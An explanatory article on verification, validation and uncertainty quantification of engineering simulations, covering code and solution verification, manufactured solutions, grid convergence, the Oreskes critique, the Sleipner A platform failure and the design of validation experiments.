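# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of engineering simulations

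## What makes a simulation credible?

Engineers use verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) to establish how far they can trust a computer simulation for a particular decision. A simulation is a program that solves equations describing a physical system, such as the air flowing over a wing or the stress in a hip implant. Engineers use simulations when a physical test would cost too much, take too long or be impossible. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), written at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, gives the catastrophic failure of a full-scale reactor containment building and a transport accident involving a nuclear weapon as examples of events that can't be tested. NASA has its own standard for simulations used in critical decisions, and makers of medical devices submit simulations to regulators as evidence.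 Some AI safety researchers have proposed proofs of safety that hold relative to a mathematical model of the world, and such proofs can be no more reliable than the model.

Credibility here means the trust that the evidence warrants in a simulation's results for a given use. NASA's handbook on models and simulations (2026) defines it as the quality that elicits belief or trust in the results, but a smooth animation can elicit belief without such evidence.

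### From a question to a number

The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) works through an example in which an aluminium rod strikes an aluminium plate at high speed, and an armour designer wants to know how deep the rod goes. The quantity of interest is the output on which the decision depends. Here it is the depth of penetration as a function of the rod's speed, which the designer needs to within a couple of millimetres. The choice of quantity matters because a simulation can get the depth right and still be wrong about, say, the amount of metal that flies back out of the crater.

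The analyst first chooses a conceptual model, which describes the physical processes she will include and those she will ignore. Here she assumes that the impact is violent enough for the metal to behave like a compressible fluid, so she ignores its strength. If that assumption is wrong for the speeds in question, no later step will correct the error.

The laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy are hardly in doubt, but they do not determine the outcome until the analyst adds relations for the metal's viscosity and internal energy. These relations are approximations with uncertain parameters. The council points out that such added assumptions often hold over a much narrower range of conditions than the conservation laws do, and the narrowest range limits the whole prediction.

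Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a real rod and plate, so a program approximates them by replacing each derivative with a difference between neighbouring points and each integral with a finite sum. The algorithm may suit the problem badly, and the program may contain bugs, which the council calls "the rule, not the exception". The analyst then divides the rod and plate into a mesh of small cells and the impact into short time steps. Cells that are too large or steps that are too long add more error. Oberkampf and Trucano also include numerical error from iterative procedures that stop before converging and from the computer's rounding of numbers. The analyst must also supply inputs. The example takes the rod's dimensions, density and speed as exactly known, but in many real problems the inputs are uncertain.

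The depth is about 0.7 cm when the simulation ends. Every choice behind this figure may have shifted it from the depth in a real plate, and a reader cannot tell from the figure alone how far or in which direction.

### Four activities, and why none replaces another

Verification means checking that a program solves its stated equations correctly and accurately enough. Its two parts are code verification, which gathers evidence that the program has no errors that spoil its solution of the equations, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular run. Neither compares results with the real world, so even a fully verified program could be solving equations that describe no real system.

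Validation means determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. It requires a referent, the data or other knowledge that the analyst compares the results with. For the rod and plate, the obvious referent is a set of firing tests, but NASA also allows data from a similar system or results from a more detailed simulation. The analyst then also has to assess how closely the referent resembles the real system.

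Calibration adjusts a model's parameters to improve its agreement with data. Uncertainty quantification identifies the sources of uncertainty and computes their effect on the prediction. Like verification and validation, both activities make sense only within a context of use, which is the model's stated role and scope in answering a particular question. The context of use also includes the consequences of the simulation being wrong, according to *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

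The National Research Council illustrates how these activities differ with a bowling ball dropped from a tower. The model includes only gravity, so a fall from height h takes t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². From 60 metres that gives 3.50 seconds. The council notes that air resistance barely affects a bowling ball at these speeds but would affect a basketball. As an illustration, the usual drag equation (with a drag coefficient of 0.5 and air at 1.2 kg/m³) gives 3.56 seconds for a 6 kg bowling ball 21.6 cm across. The difference of 0.06 seconds is smaller than the timing error of about 0.1 seconds that the council assumes for its stopwatch. A basketball of 0.62 kg and 24 cm takes 4.29 seconds, which is 0.79 seconds longer than the gravity-only model predicts, so that model is accurate enough for the bowling ball but not for the basketball.

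If a program returns 3.50 seconds for the basketball, it passes verification, because that is the exact solution of its equation. Only a comparison with a real basketball can show that it is the wrong equation.

A second program, also without drag, advances the fall in steps of 1.43 seconds and moves the ball through each step at the speed it had when the step began. The ball stays still for the first step, drops 20 metres in the second and passes the 60-metre mark near the end of the third, at 4.28 seconds. That agrees with the basketball to a hundredth of a second, but only by accident. The missing drag makes the ball too fast, the coarse steps make it too slow, and at 60 metres the two errors cancel. From 100 metres the program gives 5.24 seconds, while the drag equation gives 6.21. An engineer who shortened the time step would see the 60-metre answer move away from the measurement, towards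 3.50 seconds, and would know that something was wrong. This is why Oberkampf and Trucano treat verification as the first step of validation.

Calibration can hide the same fault. If the engineer treats g as adjustable, the drag-free equation reproduces 4.29 seconds with g at 6.5 m/s². From 100 metres it then gives 5.54 seconds, which is still about 0.7 seconds too short. We can tell that 6.5 is wrong only because physicists have measured g by other means. For many parameters in working models, nobody has an independent value to compare with the fitted one.

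Varying the inputs does not correct a wrong equation. The National Research Council's example assumes that g lies between 8 and 12 m/s². The drag-free equation then gives fall times from 3.16 to 3.87 seconds, and the basketball's time of 4.29 seconds is outside that range. A full uncertainty quantification would include uncertainty about the equation itself. The council found that, in practice, analysts have concentrated on uncertain inputs and given substantially less attention to other sources of uncertainty.

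Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is variability in the system itself, such as small differences in how somebody releases the ball. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more knowledge could reduce, such as not knowing g. The distinction can matter a great deal even when the probabilities are equal. The National Research Council gives the example of a weapon with a 10 percent chance of failure, a figure that doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is behind it. If the cause is variation in manufacturing, two weapons will both fail about one time in a hundred, and a large stockpile is almost certain to contain many that work. If the cause is a 10 percent chance that the science behind the design is wrong, there is a 10 percent chance that every weapon in the stockpile will fail.

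### Where the discipline came from

Operations researchers, who model things like factories, economies and battles, were arguing about verification and validation decades before engineers wrote standards for them. Oberkampf and Trucano judged many of these researchers' models too complex to validate in any meaningful way. Specialists in fluid dynamics, by contrast, could compare their simulations with experiments. A committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) began to settle the terms in 1992 and published a guide in 1998, after six years of debate. *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues, 2016) describes the guide as the first engineering standards document on the verification and validation of simulations. The committee took its definition of validation word for word from the US Department of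 Defense, but changed the department's definition of verification to make clear that it covers the accuracy of the numerical solution.

The terms "verification" and "validation" still mislead people who come from software. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defined verification as checking that each phase of software development meets the requirements set by the previous phase, and validation as testing whether a program meets its requirements. A program can satisfy both definitions and still give wrong answers about the physical world if its requirements don't specify how accurate those answers must be.

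ASME followed in 2006 with a guide for solid mechanics, the study of how solid bodies deform and break, and has since built a family of documents around that guide. The older documents have the prefix V&V and the newer ones VVUQ. As of March 2026, the family stood as follows.

| Document | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| VVUQ 1 | 2022 | Shared terms and key concepts |
| V&V 10 | 2019 | Verification and validation in solid mechanics |
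| V&V 10.1 | 2012 | A detailed worked example for solid mechanics |
| VVUQ 10.2 | 2021 | The role of uncertainty quantification in solid mechanics |
| V&V 20 | 2009 | Measuring the accuracy of fluid-flow and heat-transfer simulations at a given validation point |
| VVUQ 20.1 | 2024 | One overall measure of disagreement across many points or variables |
| VVUQ 30.1 | 2024 | Scaling from experimental facilities to real nuclear power systems |
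| V&V 40 | 2018 | How much credibility a medical-device model needs, given the risk of the decision |
| VVUQ 40.1 | 2026 | A worked example of V&V 40 on part of an artificial knee |
| VVUQ 50.1 | 2025 | The life cycle of a model, with manufacturing as the setting |
| VVUQ 60.1 | 2025 | Choosing simulation software |

ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page also lists subcommittees on machine learning, pharmaceutical products and airframe structures, but the VVUQ family has no documents in these fields yet.

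### The case that validation is impossible

In 1994, four years before the AIAA guide appeared, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Science* that the vocabulary of verification and validation was a mistake. Their paper, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, addressed models of groundwater and rock chemistry, particularly those that supported the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy had described validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and her colleagues held that nobody can determine this, even in principle.

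They begin by arguing that verifying a statement means demonstrating its truth, which is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently known to be correct. Mathematics has such systems, but a groundwater model is open. It needs values for the porosity and conductivity of rock that nobody has measured everywhere, and drilling enough holes to measure them could change the rock. It also averages over pores and cracks too small to represent, and even its data depend on assumptions built into the instruments.

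In an open system, neither a failed prediction nor a successful one is conclusive. When a prediction fails, the modeller often cannot tell whether the main hypothesis or one of the many auxiliary assumptions is wrong. When a prediction succeeds, other models would have produced the same output, and two errors may have cancelled out in a way no one can detect. A true model would match the data, but inferring from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

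Oreskes and colleagues also criticise a common practice in hydrology. Modellers tuned a model to one half of the data and then "verified" it on the other half. The second comparison usually went badly, so they tuned the model again, and the supposed test became part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the outcome "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists compared a model's forecast with what later happened. None of the forecasts was accurate. In some cases, the modellers had calibrated on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

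They argue that models can only be confirmed, and that confirmation is always partial and a matter of degree. More observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that a model's conception is sound, but never certain. They want scientists to rate the fit as excellent, good, fair or poor, and to use models mainly to guide further study. They briefly extend the argument to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

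### The engineers' reply and its price

Engineers mostly answer that they never claimed their models were true. As the AIAA committee defined it, validation determines how accurate a model is for an intended use, and the AIAA's *Guide for Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulation* (1998) states that engineering simulations "only need to be useful, not perfect". The National Research Council likewise holds that verification and validation are not yes/no questions. On this view, a model of the falling bowling ball is validated if its error is known to be small enough for the purpose, even though the model cannot be proven true.

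The reply seems right about the logical part of the 1994 argument. As the paper itself states, that part applies to every empirical claim, so it gives no special reason to distrust simulations. The practical part, however, applies more strongly to some simulations than to others. An engineer can fire a hundred rods at a hundred plates and measure each one beforehand, but nobody can run a waste repository through its service life before deciding whether to build it.

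In their reply, however, Oberkampf and Trucano concede that models of physics "cannot be proven correct, they can only be disproved", that nobody can prove a complex program free of errors, and that verification and validation assess only the specific cases tested. They also regard validation of underground transport models, which Oreskes and colleagues had in mind, as extremely difficult if not impossible. Calling a model "validated" therefore means nothing without a stated quantity of interest, tolerance and range of conditions.

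Someone also has to decide how much error is tolerable. Oreskes and colleagues had met an early form of the reply in the Yucca Mountain work, where analysts proposed to accept any model that was good enough for its task, which was to show whether the repository would meet federal regulations. They objected that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. When another hydrologist suggested relaxing a performance criterion if the data could not support such a precise prediction, they asked who decides what is acceptable. The engineers' definition does not specify who decides. Validation can measure an error of 0.06 seconds, but whether that error is tolerable depends on what the number is used for and who bears the consequences if it is wrong.

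The most serious limitation of validation concerns untested cases. Oberkampf and Trucano note that validation does not specifically address how accurate a model will be in conditions that differ from those of the comparison. Those are usually the conditions that matter. In the National Research Council's example, the tower is 60 metres high, but the question is about a fall from 100 metres. Engineered systems such as a containment building or a weapon in a road accident cannot be fully tested either, just as a repository cannot. The council adds that when a problem has many parameters, virtually any new case lies outside the region that existing tests cover.

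## Does the code solve its equations correctly, and how large is the numerical error?

With time steps of 1.43 seconds, the falling-ball program overshoots the exact fall time of 3.50 seconds by about 0.8 seconds. Halving the steps gives 3.86 seconds, an error of 0.36, and halving them again gives 3.68, an error of 0.18. Each halving of the step roughly halves the error, and both parts of verification rely on this pattern. Engineers can check whether the code contains a mistake by measuring how fast the error shrinks on a problem with a known exact answer. They can also use the changes from one run to the next to estimate roughly how much error is left when the exact answer is unknown.

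### How fast the error should shrink

Discretisation is the step that replaces continuous equations with arithmetic on a mesh and in time steps, and the discretisation error is the difference between the result and the exact solution of the original equations. On a fine enough mesh it follows the rule

E ≈ C hᵖ

where h is the spacing of the mesh, C is a constant that depends on the problem, and p is the order of accuracy. Halving h divides the error by 2 if the method is first order, by 4 if it is second order and by 8 if it is third order.

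Analysts can work out p before running the code. Codes usually approximate the second derivative of u at a point x by [u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)]/h². A Taylor series, which expresses a smooth function near a point through its derivatives there, shows that this equals u″(x) plus h²/12 times the fourth derivative, plus terms in h⁴ and higher. The odd powers of h cancel because the outer points are equally far from x on either side. The largest remaining error is proportional to h², so the formal order is 2. The falling-ball program is only first order because it uses the speed at the start of each step, which has no such symmetry.

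A code can have different orders of accuracy in space and time. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, derives second order in space and first order in time for a simple heat-conduction scheme. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) reports the same orders for part of a fusion code. As such a code is refined, halving both the cell size and the time step will eventually only halve the error, because most of the error will come from the time step. Reducing the error fourfold requires quartering the time step when the cell size is halved.

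### Checking a code against a chosen answer

To measure the order of accuracy that a code actually achieves, an engineer needs a problem with a known solution. Few realistic problems have one, and those that do tend to be too simple. Roy gives the example of flow between two parallel plates, one of which slides past the other. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so its second derivative is zero, and a bug in the viscous term that contains that derivative would not affect the result.

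In the method of manufactured solutions, the engineer picks a solution and then works out which problem it solves. The equation −u″ = f between x = 0 and x = 1, with u equal to zero at both ends, could describe the steady temperature of a heated rod whose ends stay at zero degrees.

She chooses u = sin(πx). Differentiating twice gives u″ = −π² sin(πx), so the source term must be f = π² sin(πx). This pattern doesn't have to match a real heater, because the test concerns only the mathematics. She runs the code with this f to compute u. With two cells, the value at the midpoint is the only unknown. The second-difference formula turns the equation into 8u = π², so the code should return 1.234, whereas the chosen solution there is exactly 1. She repeats the run on finer meshes and records the error at the midpoint.

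The table gives these errors for a correct code and for one with a bug that sets u to zero one mesh point before the right end of the rod.

| Cells | Error, correct code | Smaller by a factor of | Error, faulty code | Smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0530 | | 0.443 | |
| 8 | 0.0130 | 4.09 | 0.209 | 2.13 |
| 16 | 0.0032 | 4.02 | 0.101 | 2.06 |
| 32 | 0.0008 | 4.01 | 0.050 | 2.03 |

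The observed order is the logarithm of the reduction factor divided by the logarithm of the refinement factor, where the refinement factor is 2. For the last two meshes, the observed order is 2.00 for the correct code and 1.02 for the faulty one. The fault would be easy to miss in ordinary work because the curves look smooth and the answers approach the right one. The code would therefore pass a test that only checked whether the error shrinks. Other bugs leave an error that never goes away. If the code multiplied f by 1.01, for instance, the error would level off at 1 percent and the observed order would drop to zero. Roy ranks four tests from least to most rigorous: an expert's opinion that the output looks right, a check that the error is small, a check that it shrinks, and a check that it shrinks at the expected order. He recommends the last for accepting a code because it is the hardest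 to pass.

A manufactured solution tests only the parts of the code it uses. Since sin(πx) is zero at both ends, a code that ignored the user's boundary values and always used zero would pass. Roy advises choosing smooth functions whose derivatives don't vanish, and balancing them so that no term in the equations dominates the others. He reports such a test on two air-flow codes, Premo and Wind, using five meshes from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points. Both codes showed about second-order accuracy, as they should. He adds that a more general test would use stretched and skewed meshes. *A Jacobian-free Newton-Krylov method for high-order cell-centred finite volume solid mechanics* (2026) gives a reason to do so, since its solutions on some regular meshes converged slightly faster than theory predicts, which it attributes to errors cancelling out.

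Published results are not always as clear as those in the table. *Implicit-adjoint finite-volume topology optimization of two-dimensional conjugate heat transfer* (2026) uses the two-dimensional version of the same solution, sin(πx) sin(πy), and reports an order of 2.00. For heat carried by a moving fluid, where the formal order is 1, it reports 0.81 and describes this as consistent with the theory. That may well be right, but only tests on finer meshes would show whether the order rises to 1.

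In their Sandia report, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Salari and Knupp claim that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They support this with blind tests on codes containing mistakes, which also showed what kinds the method misses. Roy notes that it generally can't find mistakes that only make a code slow or prone to crashing. Patrick Roache, who first proposed the method with Stanly Steinberg, went further in a paper with the same title and wrote of a "theorem-like quality". This seems fair for the options that an engineer has tested, but a large code has many physical models and boundary conditions, and each one that changes the equations needs its own source terms.

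### Estimating the error when nobody knows the answer

In a real analysis there is no chosen solution to compare with. The analyst can still run the same problem on several meshes and use the rule E ≈ C hᵖ in reverse. Suppose a code gives a peak stress of 11.60 on a coarse mesh, 10.40 on a mesh with half the spacing and 10.10 after halving the spacing again. If the exact value is F and the error on the finest mesh is e, the rule says that

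- 10.10 = F + e
- 10.40 = F + 2ᵖ e
- 11.60 = F + 4ᵖ e

Subtracting neighbouring lines removes F. The differences are 0.30 and 1.20, and the second is 2ᵖ times the first, so 2ᵖ = 4 and the observed order is 2. The analyst can now solve for the exact value:

F ≈ 10.10 + (10.10 − 10.40)/(4 − 1) = 10.00

This step is called Richardson extrapolation. Lewis Fry Richardson used it early in the twentieth century to improve his hand-calculated estimates of the stresses in a masonry dam. In the example, the estimated errors on the three meshes are 1.60, 0.40 and 0.10, each a quarter of the one before.

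The extrapolated value is itself only an estimate. According to Roy, the true solution is as likely to lie above it as below it, so an error band that reached only as far as 10.00 would contain the truth about half the time. In 1994 Roache proposed the grid convergence index, which widens the band by a safety factor:

index = safety factor × |10.10 − 10.40| / 10.10 / (2ᵖ − 1)

With a safety factor of 1.25, the index is 1.25 × 0.0297/3, or about 1.2 percent, so the analyst would report 10.10 ± 0.125. Roache recommends 1.25 when three meshes yield an observed order that matches the formal one. With only two meshes, the analyst has to assume the order, and Roache recommends a factor of 3, which would raise the index here to about 3 percent. Both factors are based on experience. Roy cites two studies of fluid-flow problems, one with at least sixteen meshes per case. A factor of 1.25 worked well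 in both, though in one of them this finding was specifically for the finer meshes. In 2004, specialists still disagreed about which factor would give 95 percent confidence.

Many analysts skip all this and report only how much the answer changed between the last two meshes. Roy shows that this can be misleading, because the same 5 percent change implies an error of about 0.7 percent for a third-order method with the mesh spacing halved, but about 9 percent for a first-order method with the spacing cut by a factor of 1.5. An analyst could also make the change as small as she liked by barely refining the mesh.

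NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from a US partnership that develops flow-simulation software, works through the pressure in a supersonic engine inlet. Three successively finer meshes give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050, from which the tutorial calculates an observed order of 1.79, against a theoretical 2, and an index of 0.10 percent on the finest mesh. It then divides the index of the medium mesh by 2ᵖ times that of the fine mesh, gets 1.002, and concludes that the meshes are fine enough for the rule to hold. This check is much weaker than it looks, because when p comes from the same three results, the ratio always equals the fine result divided by the medium one, here 0.97050/0.96854. Any three results that lie close together will therefore pass. It is more informative to compare the observed order with the theoretical one, or to run a fourth mesh and compare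 its result with the predicted value. For the stress example, a fourth mesh should give about 10.025.

These estimates also assume that the errors from rounding and from stopping an iterative procedure too early are negligible. A small change between iterations is poor evidence that the procedure has converged, because it may have stalled. Roy prefers to check the residual, the amount by which the current solution fails to satisfy the discretised equations. For measuring the order, he wants the iteration and rounding errors to be at least a hundred times smaller than the discretisation error. In the stress example, they would have to be below 0.001 on the finest mesh.

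Whether an index of 1.2 percent is acceptable depends on the limit set for the error. NASA counts a model as verified only if its significant numerical errors are within assigned upper bounds. The estimate also applies to only one quantity of interest. Stresses come from derivatives of displacements and usually converge more slowly, so a mesh that gives accurate displacements can give inaccurate stresses.

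### Where mesh refinement stops working

The most common obstacle is the amount of computation required. In three dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 8, so the finest of three meshes has 64 times as many cells as the coarsest, and it often needs shorter time steps. Analysts can refine by less than a factor of 2, and the NPARC Alliance accepts factors down to 1.1. The differences between runs are then smaller, and errors from iteration and rounding can distort them.

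If even the finest mesh is too coarse for the rule to hold, the formulas give nearly meaningless numbers or no result. Had the three stresses been 10.00, 10.40 and 10.10, the two differences would have had opposite signs and no order would fit them. Roy warns that on such meshes no safety factor is sure to be large enough. The analyst can refine the mesh further, refine it only where the solution changes fastest, or report the spread of results without calling it an error estimate. Finite-element codes, which are common in structural analysis, can also use estimators that need only one mesh. The most widely used compare the computed gradients, such as stresses, with a smoothed version of them. These mostly estimate the error in the total energy, and Roy notes that converting this into an error in the quantity of interest generally takes rules of thumb.

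Shock waves cause a different problem, because pressure and density jump across them and the Taylor series behind the method assumes smooth functions. Many second-order codes are designed to drop to first order near a shock to keep the solution stable. The NPARC Alliance regards extrapolation as invalid close to a shock but still usable for quantities computed over the entire flow, such as drag. Roy describes a study of air flowing over a cone at eight times the speed of sound. The estimated errors in surface heating reached 8 percent on the coarsest mesh and about 0.5 percent on the finest where the flow was smooth. The results behaved as second order except at the point where the analysts had switched the model from smooth to turbulent flow. In 2004 Roy called manufactured solutions with shocks an open research issue. Developers can instead test a code on simple shock problems with exact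 solutions.

At a singularity, the exact solution is infinite. In the standard theory of elastic solids, the stress near a crack tip grows as one over the square root of the distance to the tip, so each halving of the element size raises the computed peak by about 40 percent, without limit. An analyst can model the small rounding that a real corner has, or choose a quantity that stays finite, such as the stress at a fixed distance from the singularity.

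A refinement study can work for a turbulent flow if the model computes only the average flow. It is harder for simulations that follow individual eddies, because in many of them the cell size also determines which eddies the program computes and which it approximates with a formula. A finer mesh then changes the equations as well as the error in solving them. The analyst can separate the two effects by fixing the size of the smallest eddies the program computes and refining the mesh below that size, but this takes considerable computing time.

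Turbulent flows are also chaotic, so small differences grow exponentially. If they double every second, a rounding error in the sixteenth digit reaches the first digit after about 50 seconds. Simulations on two meshes will then give completely different flows at a given moment, even if both meshes are excellent. Analysts therefore compare long-run averages. An average over a finite time has a sampling error, and halving it takes a run about four times as long. The run has to continue until this error is much smaller than the difference between the two meshes' averages.

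Closed commercial codes restrict what a user can test. Roy notes that manufactured solutions require a code to accept arbitrary source terms, which may mean modifying it. Some vendors allow this through ordinary inputs, as COMSOL's *Verify Simulations with the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2015) demonstrates. Where a vendor doesn't, users can run problems with exact solutions or compare the code with another one. Roy warns that the other code may be unverified too, and that codes developed from the same earlier code can share its mistakes. Mesh refinement needs no access to the source code, and Ansys' *Numerical Errors*, part of the documentation for a commercial package, calls systematic refinement the most practical way to estimate the error. A neural network that imitates a simulation usually has no formal order of accuracy to test.

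### The sinking of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, began to leak in a fjord near Stavanger and sank in 18 minutes. The 22 people on board escaped. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, had been lowering the 110-metre structure into the water so that it could attach the deck. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

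The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, four of which rose to form shafts. Small triangular voids between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand the pressure of the surrounding fjord. The engineers had calculated the forces in the walls with NASTRAN, a finite-element program. The finite-element method divides a structure into blocks called elements, calculates forces at a few points in each one and interpolates between them.

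In *Resonating Cultures*, Wackers (2004) reconstructs the design from internal reports and interviews with the engineers. They had thinned the walls to save weight and then found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. To fix this, they filled in the sharp corners of each tricell and represented the fill with an extra triangular element, which left four elements along the wall instead of six. Some elements in the tricells were also skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees away from a right angle.

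On this mesh, the program underestimated the shear force near the ends of the wall, the force that tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. An extract from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives the underestimate as 47 percent. Wackers, who also relies on SINTEF's recalculations, gives about 43 percent. If both percentages are relative to the true force, that force was between 1.75 and 1.9 times the computed one. Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the causes the engineers had identified.

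The investigators traced the error to the mesh rather than to a bug in NASTRAN, which makes it a failure of solution verification. A second run with twice as many elements in the tricell would probably have shown a sharp change in the shear force. *NBC Number 06* (2016), from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, has since turned the tricell into an exercise in which readers refine the mesh themselves. An engineer could also have done an even simpler check on paper. When water presses evenly on a straight wall supported at both ends, the shear forces at the two ends must add up to the whole load, and this total can be compared with the program's output.

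The mesh was not the only cause. The wall failed under a water head of about 65 metres, which is the pressure at the bottom of a column of water that high. It was meant to carry 70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should not have failed below 105. The rules in the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, however, gave a failure head of 120 metres. If that figure assumes the correct forces, the wall would have passed the check even with a perfect mesh. Collins and colleagues also found that the stirrups, steel bars that resist shear, stopped just below the point of failure, and that another set of bars across the corner was too short. Either extending the stirrups upwards or lengthening those bars by about half a metre would have added some 20 metres of head, enough for the structure to survive the lowering but still well short of 105. Their own analysis put the failure at 62 metres, close to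 the actual value, but they ran it after the accident.

Veritec, an outside verifier, raised concerns about irregular elements, and two consultants then reviewed them all. The team reduced the skew in some places but judged it harmless in the tricells. Wackers therefore argues that there was "no error" at the time. No rule banned skewed elements, an earlier platform had used similar ones, and according to the team's handbook, results were generally good for skews of up to 45 degrees. In his view, the investigators constructed the error afterwards, once they knew the outcome.

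He seems right that the engineers broke no rule, and his account explains why nobody stopped them. But they judged the elements by their shape and by what had worked before, and neither measures the error in the shear force. They could have measured it by comparing results from two meshes, without knowing that the platform would sink. Computer time was expensive in the late 1980s and the grid convergence index did not yet exist, but refining one tricell would have taken far less of that time than refining the whole platform.

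The lost gas production was worth perhaps $1 million a day, so the owners could not wait for engineers to find every flaw in the software. The designers went back to the slide-rule methods used for the first such platforms twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole replacement by hand and the builders had finished most of it.

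## How is a model tested against experiment?

A finer mesh would have given the designers of Sleipner A a better value for the shear force in the tricell wall. They used the rules in a building code to judge whether real concrete could carry that force. Mesh refinement cannot test such rules, so engineers have to test them by loading real concrete.

A validation experiment tests the model rather than the object it represents. For example, engineers might cast a section of a wall, load it until it fails, and compare the measured failure load with the one the model predicted. In an ordinary test, they would raise the load to the required level and see whether the wall holds. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) describes the validation experiment as a new type of experiment, in which "the code is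 the customer".

### Designing an experiment for a model

Oberkampf and his colleagues have the analyst run the code before the experiment is designed, find the conditions to which the answer is most sensitive, and ask the experimenters for a test under those conditions. Usually the experimenters decide what to build and where to put the gauges, then ask the analyst to predict the readings. To decide which experiments are worth the money, Oberkampf and his colleagues recommend a ranking table that comes from nuclear reactor safety. It lists the physical effects in the application, ranks them by importance, and records how well the code and the existing data cover each one. An experiment can show that the ranking is wrong, for instance by revealing an important effect missing from the table.

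The experimenters also have to measure every input the model needs. For the wall, these include the strength of that batch of concrete, the position of each steel bar and how firmly the supports hold the ends. If nobody measured the concrete's strength, the analyst would have to choose a value, and could choose one that makes a poor model match the experiment. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, therefore want the comparison to be blind. The two teams design the experiment together, but the experimenters then give the analyst only the measured inputs, withholding the measured outputs until she has made her prediction.

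The measured result needs an error estimate. Repeating the test shows random scatter but not a constant bias, such as that of a load cell that always reads 3 percent high. The experimenters may notice the bias only when they repeat the test with other instruments or at another facility. The measured result also should not depend on the code under test. In shock-wave experiments on metals, researchers often measure density, pressure and velocity, then use a shock-physics code to infer the temperature. Oberkampf and colleagues accept this for exploring how a material behaves, but not for validating predicted temperatures, because the inferred temperatures come partly from a calculation of the same kind.

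NASA wants the team to set its acceptance criteria, including the uncertainties it will allow, before validation testing begins. Once the results are in, a team that is short of time or money has a motive to decide that the error is small enough. Oberkampf and colleagues are less strict, since their process starts with a preliminary accuracy requirement and refines it along the way. Engineers often learn what accuracy they need only as the work proceeds, but a team that relaxes the requirement after seeing a bad result loses much of the value of the test.

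### From single effects to a complete missile

According to Oberkampf and colleagues, a true validation experiment on an entire complex system is extremely difficult, if not impossible. Engineers therefore break the system down into tiers and test their models at each one. Their report uses the example of a hypersonic cruise missile launched from an aircraft. The table shows one branch of that breakdown, the airframe's heat protection.

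| Tier | In the missile | What engineers can usually measure |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | The whole missile | Very little that is good enough for validation |
| System | The airframe, alongside propulsion, guidance and warhead | Little more |
| Subsystem | Heat protection, alongside structure and electrodynamics | Some useful data, at high cost and with many inputs uncertain |
| Benchmark | Turbulent hypersonic flow over a surface that ablates | Good data from specially made hardware |
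| Unit problem | Turbulent hypersonic flow over a simple body | Precise data on a single effect |

An ablating surface protects what is beneath it by wearing away and carrying off heat. The gas it releases changes the air flow, which changes the heating, which changes how fast the surface wears away. At the bottom tier, experimenters study these effects separately. They can blow gas through the wall of a simple body to see how it changes the flow without any ablation. In a separate experiment, they can study how a solid turns into gas at low temperature. At the benchmark tier, they combine flow and ablation, using a specimen that doesn't have to work as part of a missile.

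Engineers have the least evidence at the top tier, where they have to make their decision. Data become scarcer towards that tier, partly because each test costs more. Experimenters also have less control over the inputs. In a flight test, they can't set the weather and may be unable to measure flow rates or temperatures deep inside the hardware. Even a well-instrumented test shows only one outcome for a system whose behaviour varies from one unit and one flight to the next.

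They fill the gap by assuming that accurate models of the parts add up to an accurate model of the whole. Oberkampf and colleagues admit that this assumption "rests heavily on linear-system thinking" and is weaker when effects on different tiers interact strongly, as they do in the missile's coating. A model of the flow and a model of the ablation may each pass their unit tests, but once the two are coupled, a small error in the heating changes the gas release, which in turn changes the heating. No unit experiment can reveal this, so the benchmark tier deserves a larger share of the budget than its place in the table suggests.

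NASA advises teams to validate their models as the real system is built. Engineers can then determine how each component behaves before assembly makes its behaviour hard to separate from the many interactions between components.

### The ASME procedure

Engineers need a way to judge the difference between simulated and measured values of the same quantity. Many plot both on a graph and report "good agreement". *Measures of agreement between computation and experiment*, a paper from Sandia, calls such graphical comparisons valuable but "essentially qualitative".

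ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), or V&V 20 for short, borrows its method from the analysis of measurement errors. If S is the simulated value and D the measured one, the comparison error is

E = S − D

S differs from the true value because of numerical error, errors in the inputs and the error of the model itself. D differs from it because of measurement error. The true value cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

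E = model error + numerical error + input error − measurement error

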